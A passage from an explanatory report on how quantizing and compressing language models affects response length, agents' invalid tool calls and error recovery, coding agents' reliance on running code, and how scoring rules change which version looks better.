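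The pattern differed for Mistral-7B. The cache quantization methods, KIVI and GEAR, lengthened 45 to 49% of its responses by at least half and shortened fewer than 3% by that much. The eviction methods, H2O and StreamingLLM, lengthened about as many responses as they shortened. The temperature runs shortened about 45% of responses and lengthened 18 to 20%, whether the temperature went up or down. Since opposite changes had the same effect, the run at temperature 1 may have produced unusually long responses or differed in some other way. Quantization and eviction clearly had different effects, but these controls can't show how much of the difference is ordinary variation. The study also stopped every response at 1,024 tokens, so responses already longer than about 680 tokens couldn't grow by half.

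Longer responses can cancel the speed gained from compression. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests with a smaller Llama model, H2O generated tokens 1.34 times as fast as the original. At that speed, a response 1.5 times as long as the original's takes 12% longer to finish. KIVI was slightly slower than the original in the same test, so a response of that length would take about 53% longer.

The extra text didn't clearly make responses better. Gao and colleagues chose 200 requests for which compression had lengthened the response, then measured how similar the responses were in meaning to ChatGPT's. The original model scored 49.6, KIVI 50.7 and the other three compressors about 46. A lower score doesn't prove that a response is worse, though, because ChatGPT's response is only one possible good answer.

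### Agents that can recover from mistakes

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling software tools and reading the results. It can often correct a mistake before the task ends, which makes the final score less sensitive to damage. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested agents on customer-service tasks with a simulated customer. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks, over 456 attempts with each version:

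| | Original | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools the agent didn't have | 649 | 1,646 |
| Share of all the agent's calls | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Attempts ended by too many errors | 5 | 46 |

The 1.3-point difference in final score is smaller than the 1.5-point change seen when a run was repeated. The gap stayed small because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per attempt, and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores from the same logs with a limit of two failed calls, the gap grew to 16.7 points. The stricter score would matter to a company whose agents can't safely make repeated mistakes.

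Nearly all the 4-bit version's invalid calls named tools that the original had also called by mistake. Quantization made an existing mistake more common, and models that rarely made it were mostly unaffected. Error rates rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task type.

Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Quantization Affects Coding Agents*, found that a compressed agent reached its answers differently. They gave coding agents 115 competition problems three times each, with a tool for running their programs. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded in 27 of its 345 attempts, 17 of them without using the tool. Its 4-bit AWQ version succeeded in 25, all with the tool. The scores are nearly equal, but the compressed model depends on being able to run its code. That would matter in a system without the tool, though it isn't necessarily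 worse, since testing a program before submitting it is good practice.

None of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss of accuracy after correction for multiple tests, but the largest Qwen model's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ. Treating each problem's three attempts as a single unit gave $p = 0.051$, so the study doesn't rule out a real loss.

The scoring rule can decide which version looks better. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested how 8-bit and 4-bit agents recovered when a tool temporarily failed. For Llama-3.1-8B with one prompt, the 4-bit version led by 17.5 points when each version was scored only on tasks it could complete without faults. Scoring both versions on the same tasks removed the difference. When the whole process was scored, the 8-bit version led by 28.3 points. Requiring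 strictly formatted output when scoring the same logs gave the 4-bit version a 15-point lead, because the 8-bit version had broken the format rules far more often.
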